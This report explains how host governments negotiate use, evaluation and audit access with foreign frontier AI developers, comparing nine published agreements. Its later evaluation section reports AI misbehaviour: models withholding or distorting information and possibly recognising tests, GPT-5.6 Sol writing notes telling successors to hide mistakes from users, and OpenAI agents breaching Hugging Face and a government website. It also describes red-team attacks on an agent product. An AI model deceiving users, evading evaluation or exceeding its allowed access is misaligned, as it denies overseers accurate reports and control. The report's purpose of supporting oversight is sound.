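# How governments negotiate access, audit and training with foreign AI developers

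## What is being negotiated, and between whom?

Most governments that use advanced AI depend on models from companies abroad, chiefly in the United States. They negotiate with those companies over the right to use the models, to test them and to check how the companies behave. The company's own government is a third party to every deal of this kind, because it can block access that the other two have agreed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic, a San Francisco company, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)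 reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos only days before, after weeks of talks, and that the EU then lost it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

### The three parties

The company in these negotiations is a frontier developer, which builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The host state is the one whose public bodies or citizens use a foreign developer's systems, or whose territory houses them. The home state is the one whose law governs the developer and can restrict what it supplies to foreigners. It is not always obvious from the location of the developer's headquarters. Google DeepMind has its main office in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

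Officials in host states want the models partly for ordinary administrative work and partly for defence, since a model that could help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's network can help the network's operators find it first. They also want to know what new models can do before criminals and hostile states find out. Many also want to depend less on foreign companies. European officials and other US allies have complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

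The British government has committed some money to that last wish. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two contracts under a £180 million programme that buys from British AI firms and lets them keep their intellectual property. One winner will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other will try to make the computing behind government AI cheaper. Neither contract is for a frontier model. A British industry coalition that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for one, but for now a ministry that wants the most capable systems has to get them from foreign developers.

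Developers want customers, and governments are large ones. Developers also benefit from government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute is an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can also cite a good result in a dispute. When Anthropic disputed Lutnick's order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it pointed out that the US government and the UK institute had both helped to probe the model's safeguards before launch.

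Developers are warier of testers who can also punish them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes companies as reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. It also argues that a close relationship with the US security establishment is commercially valuable to American developers, and that a company on bad terms with Washington has little room to refuse its requests. A host state is therefore negotiating with a company that also has to satisfy another, usually more important, government. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and a significant allocation of computing power.

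The home state has reasons both to restrict foreign access to its models and to encourage it. The June letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). American officials also want to look at new models before allies do. But Chatham House points out that the same administration generally favours deregulation and fears losing its lead over China. Both give it reason to want American models widely used abroad. Restriction and wide use conflict whenever an ally asks for a model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and US policy shifted between the two several times in 2026.

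### Four things a host may ask for

Announcements tend to use the words "access" and "partnership" for very different arrangements. A health ministry that uses a foreign model to summarise case notes and draft letters to patients, for example, might ask the developer for any of four things, and getting one does not mean getting the others.

The ministry already has **use access**, which is permission to run a model for its own work. It pays for accounts, and its staff send in notes and get summaries back. They learn from experience whether the summaries are good, but otherwise the ministry sees only what any other customer sees. Use access also comes with the supplier's conditions. Anthropic, for example, required customers using Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. A ministry with patient records would have to accept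 that, negotiate an exception or use something else. A ministry would have to negotiate even use access to a restricted model, which the developer supplies only to approved users because of its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released one such model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in software.

Next the ministry asks to test how often the model invents a drug dose, and whether a stranger could hide an instruction in an email that makes it reveal another patient's file. **Evaluation access** is permission to test a model's capabilities and safeguards, before or after release. The ministry could run some of these tests from an ordinary account, but that would give it only released models with their safeguards switched on.

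A test that the UK institute published in December 2026 suggests what more is possible. Its staff spent five months building a simulated company network, then had two OpenAI models attack it without the usual safeguards against such requests. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in after just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute considered the result a minimum for what the models can do. However, the simulation had no human defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on networks that people are actively guarding.

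Suppose the developer has promised to store the ministry's patient records inside the country and never to train on them. If the ministry asks for proof, it needs evidence from the company's storage systems and access logs, because testing the model will not show what happens to the records. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence that the developer did not select alone. A certificate or summary that the company wrote about itself does not qualify, even if it is truthful. An **audit right** is an enforceable entitlement, in a contract or a statute, to carry out such a check.

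Audit is the hardest of the four to get, and its absence matters beyond patient data. The UK institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to them, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. They added that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. Some may never be released, and an evaluator who waits for public versions learns about the rest only after a long delay.

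Finally, the ministry asks the developer to teach its nurses and clerks to write good instructions and spot bad answers. This is a **skills programme**, which trains staff rather than a model. It can be useful, and it is the easiest thing to announce politically. It gives the ministry no rights against the company, and no information about the model beyond what the teachers choose to share.

### Four legal forms

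A developer might promise to let the health ministry test each new version before nurses start using it, then introduce one without warning. How much such a promise is worth depends on the document it appears in.

If the promise is in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed statement of shared intentions that usually has no legal force, the ministry can complain, tell the press, or stop doing what it promised in return, but it generally cannot sue. Governments still sign MOUs because they are quick to agree and because a company may accept terms in one that its lawyers would strike out of a contract. Australia's agreement with Anthropic is an MOU, as is a research agreement between the UK institute and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the institute, despite its reputation, cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

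A procurement contract is enforceable. If the supplier breaks a testing promise written into it, the ministry can withhold payment, claim damages or terminate, depending on the terms and on which country's courts hear the dispute. The contract can also include an audit right. However, the usual remedies are money and termination, and neither gives the ministry a working model. Suppliers also commonly exclude liability for complying with the law, which would cover an order like Lutnick's.

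An infrastructure agreement covers data centres, electricity, land and chips. It often has many signatories, and it usually consists of a general political text with the binding terms in separate leases and power contracts. A promise to allow model testing would be unusual in such an agreement, but the government may have leverage over the developer through the next building permit or grid connection. That leverage weakens once the government has spent its own money on the site.

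Foreign law can also apply to machines that a country hosts on its own soil. Under a US rule of November 2026, suppliers of advanced American chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to sell large amounts of computing power to customers in China and certain other countries, or to companies under their control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that foreign data centres are expected to check their customers accordingly.

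A statute differs from all of these because the developer does not have to sign anything. The EU's AI Act is the main example. Articles 91 and 92 let the AI Office demand information and documents from providers of general-purpose models, and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses risks a fine. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the American arrangement of June 2026, under which developers voluntarily show the US government certain models before release and a classified threshold determines which ones. In practice, a statute's reach is limited to companies that want to do business in the host's market, and few markets are as large as the EU's.

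### Closed and open-weight models

All of this bargaining assumes that the developer can withhold something, which depends on how it distributes the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn a question into an answer. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The ministry's clerk sends a request over the internet to those computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Because every request goes through those computers, the developer can record it, refuse it, or pass it to a different model. For instance, when Anthropic's filters block a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. The developer can also cut off a customer at once, which is why Lutnick's letter took effect within hours.

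The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so the ministry can download them, run the model on its own servers and keep patient data in its own building. It can also test the model as extensively and aggressively as it likes. No one can switch the copy off from abroad, so the ministry can keep using it without further permission from the developer or the home state. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

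A ministry that runs an open-weight model itself has to find the computers and engineers and secure the system. It cannot tell from the weights what data the company trained them on, so some questions for an audit remain. Open-weight models have also tended to lag behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as frontier closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. A lag of half a year may hardly matter for summarising case notes, but a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with newer models has more reason to worry about it.

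### From voluntary testing to export controls

The first arrangements were about testing. Britain founded its AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments examine models before release. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. These arrangements were voluntary, and the developers' home state encouraged them at the time.

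In 2025 the emphasis shifted towards supply, with host states negotiating over computing capacity and public services as well as the right to examine models. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of national partnerships, and plans followed for data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. The US government backed this approach, and Chatham House links that support to a preference for bilateral deals over multilateral ones.

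In April 2026, Anthropic released the first version of Mythos only to selected partners, and the question of who could use a model at all became a prominent issue. The June letter followed. Later that month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners.

In September the Trump administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute for testing until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 11 October it had reversed that request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later the administration had not published its framework for reviewing new models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,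 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK institute's results for OpenAI's two Astra models, on 1 December, showed that at least one American developer was giving it access to recent models that autumn.

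## What do the published agreements commit each side to?

The published agreements commit both sides to very little. Most clauses list subjects to discuss or opportunities to explore. None of the nine agreements compared here gives the host government an audit right in any published text or summary. Only Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind has a published text that promises a government testing body access to frontier models. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic has the most definite terms for supplying tools, but neither side has announced any role for Rwanda in testing.

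### The Australian text

Australia's agreement with Anthropic is short, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published it in full as *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 1 April 2026. The first part expresses shared values and ends with clause 1.4, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts". Several later clauses are only items in a list that this sentence introduces.

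Clause 2.1, on safety, lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of what new models can do and what risks they carry. The clause does not specify which models, how often or how soon. Anthropic would satisfy it either by giving the institute six weeks with an unreleased model or by presenting slides in Canberra a month after the launch.

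Clause 3.1 concerns Anthropic's Economic Index, the company's research on how people use its Claude models across the economy. The two sides would use it to study productivity and wider economic effects, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. A labour ministry could learn things from it that a household survey would miss, since Anthropic has records of what its users ask for. But the data would not include a mining company that uses a rival's model. Anthropic also compiles the figures, and the clause gives officials no access to the underlying records, so they would have to trust Anthropic's figures.

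The firmest promise is in clause 3.3, which says Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers, published on 23 March, nine days before the signing. In an email released with the ministerial brief *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a senior official told Anthropic that he wanted to discuss how the MOU could recognise these expectations. The promise required little of Anthropic at the time, because it had not yet opened its Sydney office and was still exploring investment in Australian data centres. Clauses 3.2 and 4.1, on energy supply and on forecasting infrastructure needs, are looser, and neither mentions a sum of money.

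Under clauses 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic will "promote and support skills development for workers", possibly with two Australian bodies, the National AI Centre and the Future Skills Organisation. The MOU gives no budget or number of training places. It also offers local industry and researchers benefits through access to Anthropic's "infrastructure", but doesn't define the word. On the day of the signing, Anthropic separately announced A$3 million in API credits (prepaid use of its models through a programming interface) for four research institutions. These credits are not in the MOU, but they were the most concrete benefit of Amodei's visit. At one of the institutions, the Australian National University, a medical team is using Claude to analyse genetic data on rare diseases.

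Under clause 5.3, Australia and Anthropic will "explore opportunities" for the public service to use Anthropic's models, including help with building staff capability and choosing the first uses. Departments still have to buy any accounts they want. The clause also mentions ensuring that Anthropic's models reflect democratic values, which is the closest the MOU comes to giving Australia influence over the models, but the MOU sets out no way to decide whether a model reflects those values.

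The parties declare in the MOU's closing statement that they do not intend it to have legal effect. The MOU gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, leaves Australia free to deal with other companies, and commits neither side to any later arrangement. This protects Australia as well as Anthropic, because Australia has not promised to buy anything, hand over data or approve a building. In return for its own loose promises, Anthropic got a public endorsement, a conversation about infrastructure planning and a possible route into government departments.

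The omissions matter more for a government that is worried about safety. The MOU contains no audit right and, apart from the data-centre expectations, no standard to audit against. Anthropic does not promise to show Australia any model before release or to report incidents. If Anthropic discovered that criminals had used Claude against an Australian hospital, nothing in the MOU would oblige it to tell the Australian government. Any such duty would have to come from legislation or a further agreement. The agenda for officials' one-hour technical safety meeting with Anthropic, in the same release as the ministerial brief, included "reporting protocols" for a potential crisis affecting public safety, but the MOU contains no such protocol.

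Three weeks later Australia signed a second agreement, with firmer wording. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft "commits to meeting" the data-centre expectations, where Anthropic had promised to align with them. The safety clauses are longer and specify who will do what. Microsoft "will engage" in technical exchanges and collaborative research, including on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities, and intends to study with the institute how people come to depend emotionally on chatbots. Microsoft has operated in Australia for more than 40 years and already supplies the public service under a government-wide contract, which may have made it easier to offer detail. Its MOU still has the same disclaimer of legal effect and the same three omissions as Anthropic's.

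### Anthropic's account of the same agreement

Anthropic (2026) dated its announcement 31 March, which was still the date in San Francisco. The announcement describes the safety work in stronger terms than clause 2.1. Anthropic said it would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks, and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations" with Australia's institute, but the word "evaluations" does not appear in the MOU. The announcement is also firmer on economic data, which Anthropic said it would share with the government.

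The two documents do not contradict each other. "Collaborations" in clause 2.1 could well include joint evaluations, and Anthropic may have been describing what it planned to do. But a technical exchange needs only a meeting, while an evaluation involves running tests on a model, which takes access, computing power and staff who know what to look for.

If Australia's institute asked for two weeks with a new model before launch and Anthropic offered a briefing instead, Anthropic would have kept its commitment under the MOU, because a briefing is a technical exchange. The institute could argue that the announcement promised joint evaluations. Anthropic could reply that it would hold one after the launch, since the announcement gives no timing for Australia either. A government that wants to rely on testing therefore needs a further document that specifies which models are covered, how many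 weeks before release testers get access, which safeguards they may switch off and who may see the results. The document should also cover what happens if Washington objects, as it did to British testing in September 2026.

Anthropic also wrote that the Australian arrangement mirrors those it has with safety institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view. Early access was part of the American agreements of 2024, at least as the US government described them. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's MOU set up a framework for the American institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. A developer can therefore agree to pre-release access in an MOU, but neither the Australian text nor the public summary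 of the Japanese one includes an equivalent provision.

Many readers will have seen only the stronger version of the safety commitments. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), for example, repeated the promise of joint evaluations and described the safety work as central to the MOU. The Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton (2026) were more careful in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, writing only that Anthropic intended to work with the institute on understanding advanced capabilities. Each side emphasised what its own audience cared about, and the government went further than the MOU on investment. Ayres said that the two sides were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid", whereas in the MOU Anthropic only recognises the importance of expanding energy supply and welcomes discussion.

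The loose wording on testing may also have suited Australia, because a promise of early access would have been hard to use before its AI Safety Institute had people to do the testing. On 25 May, nearly two months after the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as still "being established".

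### Britain's three agreements

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier AI developers. All three memoranda are public, voluntary and, by their own terms, not legally binding. They differ mainly in what they include about the UK's AI Security Institute.

The earliest and shortest agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February 2025. Under it, the company and the institute "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. The text does not describe that collaboration, so readers cannot tell whether it involves unreleased models. Much of the rest resembles what Australia signed a year later, including the Economic Index, support for start-ups and secure supply chains. The most specific plan is to explore how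 AI could improve the way people find government information and services online.

OpenAI's promises are weaker. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, commits both sides to collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute and developing a new programme for sharing technical information. It also lists skills workshops and OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas Britain has chosen for data centres, only as possibilities. The published text has no end date or signature block, though OpenAI (2025) named its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as the signatories.

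DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, goes furthest. Google DeepMind promises the institute evaluation access, described only as "priority technical access to its frontier models". That could mean the weights, a version with the safeguards off or an early account, and "priority" does not necessarily mean before release. British scientists also get priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools, such as AlphaGenome and the weather model WeatherNext. The public-sector terms are again exploratory. Google will look into a "Gemini for Government" offer and seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

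This agreement is also the only one of the three that expires. It lasts 36 months from the last signature. The published version does not date that signature, but the agreement probably ends around December 2028. Britain's counterpart is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which is therefore subject to orders from American authorities.

Britain promises about as little in return as Australia does. None of the three MOUs commits it to a purchase, but it can offer data. The Anthropic MOU mentions Britain's "data assets" as a basis for scientific work, and Google DeepMind will help the government decide which datasets to prepare for AI in fields such as fusion energy. Neither agreement transfers data, and Google's requires a separate agreement before the parties process personal data between them.

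The wording of these agreements is a poor guide to how much access the institute gets. OpenAI's agreement is the most tentative of the three on security, yet the models in the institute's December 2026 network test were OpenAI's. A developer can give much more access than it has promised, but the institute would have no clause to cite if the developer stopped.

### Japan, South Korea and Rwanda

Outside Britain and Australia, the public often has to rely on summaries. Japan's AI Safety Institute has signed a "memorandum of cooperation" (MOC) with each of two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and has published the title, the date and a paragraph about each. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) ("We have concluded an MOC with Anthropic") describes the first agreement, dated 29 October 2025, as covering the exchange of information and best practices on methods that companies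 use to evaluate their models. Its *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes the second, dated 29 May 2026, which also concerns how to test models. The second adds cybersecurity and safety in particular industries, but the agreement is to "exchange views" and share insights. Neither summary mentions giving the institute a model to test.

South Korea's agreement with Anthropic seems to involve more testing. DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) reports that it covers the safety and misuse of models in a Korean-language context, and red-team evaluations of autonomous agents, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* likewise mentions Korean-language evaluations with the country's AI safety institute, and sharing information on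 cyber threats that use AI. The host country can contribute something of its own to the Korean-language work, since Korean testers are more likely than Californian ones to notice a safeguard that fails in Korean.

But these are accounts of the MOU, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 17 June, and they may not match its text. In the Australian case, the announcement also promised evaluations, but the text provided for exchanges. The reports from Seoul do not establish who would run the tests, on which models, or whether Anthropic could decline.

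Rwanda's three-year MOU with Anthropic covers health, education and the public sector. It was signed on 17 February 2026, according to The New Times' *Rwanda-Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains*. Anthropic says government software teams will use Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code, and will receive API credits and hands-on training. The MOU also incorporates an education deal from late 2025, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI literacy training for public servants and a learning assistant in eight African countries. In health, Anthropic will support national goals such as eliminating cervical cancer, though the announcement gives no details of how.

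*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, covers the same points without the figures. It refers to tools for educators and to selected countries in the region, and emphasises national ownership more. Neither announcement mentions what the licences will cost after the three years, who holds the data that teachers and nurses type in, or whether Rwanda may test the models. The MOU may address these questions, but the two sides announced it without publishing the text.

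The table compares the nine agreements. Where only a summary or an announcement is public, "none mentioned" leaves open what the full text contains.

| Agreement | Use access | Evaluation access | Audit right | Skills programme | Legal force | End date | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | To explore, for the public service | None promised; technical exchanges | None | General promise to support workers' skills | None | None | Yes |
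| Australia–Microsoft, April 2026 | Continues under an existing contract | None promised; research and exchanges on methods | None | National programmes with several partners | None | None | Yes |
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | To explore, for online public services | Existing research collaboration continues; access not specified | None | None | None | None | Yes |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | To identify opportunities | None promised; existing partnership "may" expand | None | Workshops possible | None | None | Yes |
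| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to science tools; government offer to explore | "Priority technical access" for the UK institute | None | None for staff | None | 36 months from last signature | Yes |
| Japan's institute–Anthropic, October 2025 | None mentioned | Exchange on evaluation methods | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Summary only |
| Japan's institute–OpenAI, May 2026 | None mentioned | Exchange of views and insights on methods | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Summary only |
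| South Korea–Anthropic, June 2026 | General support for public-sector adoption | Red-team and Korean-language evaluations reported; terms unknown | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Announcements and press reports only |
| Rwanda–Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude and Claude Code for government developers; licences for educators | None mentioned | None mentioned | Training for developers and public servants | Not stated | Three years, so about February 2029 | Announcements only |

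### Publicity, or a first step?

Critics have called such agreements empty. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* described the British deal with OpenAI as "nebulous and non-committal", useful to politicians who want to look competitive in AI. When Australia signed with Anthropic, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, urged the government to put real funding into AI rather than rely on a non-binding MOU. He also told AAP, in *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia*, that making one company's models safe would not be enough.

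Governments partly agree with this description. *About the arrangements*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the country's agreements are about "signalling intent" and help to position it as a reliable and competitive partner. Publicity is part of the purpose of an agreement meant to attract a data centre, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

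The best evidence for the critics comes from Britain. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that, seven months after the OpenAI agreement, DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under it. DSIT was responding to a freedom-of-information request from Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native" and so has an interest in showing that governments are slow. The request covered only trials under the MOU, so it would not have captured the AI Security Institute's testing of OpenAI's models. According to Claw Times, a website that summarised a Guardian investigation, DSIT pointed to an October 2025 agreement on ChatGPT licences at the Ministry of Justice. Still, one set of licences is a modest result for an MOU that promised to look for uses throughout government.

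Defenders reply that an MOU can lead to more detailed agreements. In the clearest example, again from Britain, DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic says this builds on the February 2025 MOU, which had named online public services as a subject to explore.

It is hard to tell how much the MOU helped Anthropic win the contract. The MOU states that it does not prejudice future procurement decisions. If signing it helped, the procurement was less neutral than that statement implies; otherwise, the contract is weak evidence for the defenders. It seems most likely that the MOU helped indirectly. Anthropic says it had been working with DSIT since the signing on how to bring AI into public services, and a company that has spent months learning what a department needs will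 write a better bid without anyone favouring it. In that case the MOU is useful, but much of the benefit goes to the supplier.

Agreements on testing often record a relationship that already exists, which is the reverse of the order the defenders describe. The British MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to work the UK AI Security Institute was already doing with each company. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research MOU, with shared data and joint publications, after two years of collaboration that included model testing. South Korea fits the defenders' account better. Its science ministry signed a general MOU with OpenAI in October 2025, and in June 2026 the country's AI safety institute signed a second one on evaluation methods and benchmarks in high-risk fields, as DigitalToday reports. However, the second agreement is also an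 MOU, so it added detail without necessarily giving South Korea any rights.

Australian officials expected something similar. In a brief to ministers, they compared the MOU to a "head agreement", with detailed collaborations on safety or public-service use "possibly negotiated" later. Some of the detail may be confidential. Emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law show that on 13 March, the day after a meeting with Anthropic, a senior official circulated an updated MOU with a "Confidentiality Deed". The department withheld the deed's terms and a document on the MOU's "engagement architecture". The deed might cover early information about unreleased models, or only what the two sides told each other while negotiating. Whether anyone signed it is not public.

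Confidentiality is useful because a developer will not discuss an unreleased model or an unfixed weakness if the details could become public. But companies keep non-binding promises largely to avoid public embarrassment, which is not a risk when the public doesn't know about the promise. A host that moves its detailed terms into a confidential document therefore has more reason to make them legally binding.

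## How much can a host state examine when access is voluntary?

With voluntary access, a host state can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but much less about how its developer behaves. Developers have given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to new models and removed safeguards for its testers, which goes well beyond the wording of most published agreements. None of the government arrangements described below is known to include access to a developer's training records or unrestricted access to its staff. Private assessors began to get some of this access from OpenAI in late 2026, on terms that OpenAI largely controls.

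### From an ordinary account to company records

Suppose a host state's AI safety institute wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a hospital network. Its evaluators could start by sending requests from an ordinary account and reading the replies. Researchers call this black-box testing because the evaluators cannot see how the model produces its answers. It shows how the public product behaves, including whether it refuses a dangerous request, and skilled testers can learn a lot from it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. The testers attacked the released product, though earlier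 access had helped them understand its design.

If the model refuses to attack the hospital, however, the evaluators cannot tell whether it is unable or only unwilling. A criminal who got round the refusals might get a very different response. Evaluators therefore ask for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, to measure what the model can do. They also need to test how well the safeguards work when they are on, preferably knowing how the developer built them. OpenAI gave the UK institute both kinds of access for joint work on biological misuse, including models without guardrails, prototypes of safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the automated monitors that look for misuse. A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning may learn why it let a request through, which makes the flaw easier to fix.

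If the developer permits fine-tuning, evaluators can train the model further on their own examples. This helps when a low score might be due to poor prompts. If a few hundred worked examples raise the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone with a stolen copy could train it to stop refusing requests. But the results apply to the altered model rather than the one the developer will release, and if the score does not rise, the evaluators may have chosen poor examples.

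White-box access goes further and lets evaluators examine the model's weights and the signals inside it as it produces an answer. Developers can also show evaluators the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which customers often cannot see. Seeing more than the answers is useful because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After special training, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at noticing when someone was evaluating them. An evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell whether a model has become more honest or better at recognising tests.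 The chain of thought may help if it accurately records how the model reached its answer, which OpenAI's researchers also had to assume.

Testing a model cannot show whether its developer keeps its promises. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that later disclosures included the hacking of an Australian government website. To learn how that happened and whether OpenAI had prevented a repeat, Australian officials would need logs of the agents' actions and a chance to question the engineers. Training records can also show things that are not visible in the finished product. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model started writing notes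 telling its successors to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI found and published this itself, but an outside tester with an ordinary account might never have seen it.

Records have limits too. They contain only what the company chose to log, and there may be far too many for anyone to read.

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. They wrote that access to the weights would let auditors mount stronger attacks and study the model's workings, and that documents and data would let them examine how the developer had built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-authored, shifts the emphasis from the model to the company. It argues that a developer can cause harm with a model it never releases, through careless internal use or weak security, so an auditor has to examine how the company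 makes decisions as well as what it sells.

The same paper grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. The first level, which it calls the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells auditors and supports conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Several co-authors work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their reasoning about what model tests miss does not depend on who does the auditing.

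### How an evaluation runs, and who can stop it

The institute and the developer first agree on which model to test, which questions to investigate and when. The developer can refuse or offer something smaller. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, proposed a broad survey at OpenAI of misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers or users don't intend). OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run. The home state can also intervene at this stage, as Washington did with British testing in September 2026. The host institute can turn down an offer, but then it can learn only what an ordinary account allows.

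Next, the developer arranges secure access. It may give evaluators an account with access to an early checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development), as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. For more sensitive material, evaluators may have to work in the developer's offices on its machines. The developer can vet evaluators and reject individuals.

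The institute also has secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model to pass them, and some government tests may draw on classified knowledge. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes attempts to keep each side's material from the other. Three Google DeepMind staff wrote of one arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations. In a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute, so computing time need not be an obstacle for a test of that size. These methods protect a fixed set of questions and would be less useful to evaluators who want to explore a company's files.

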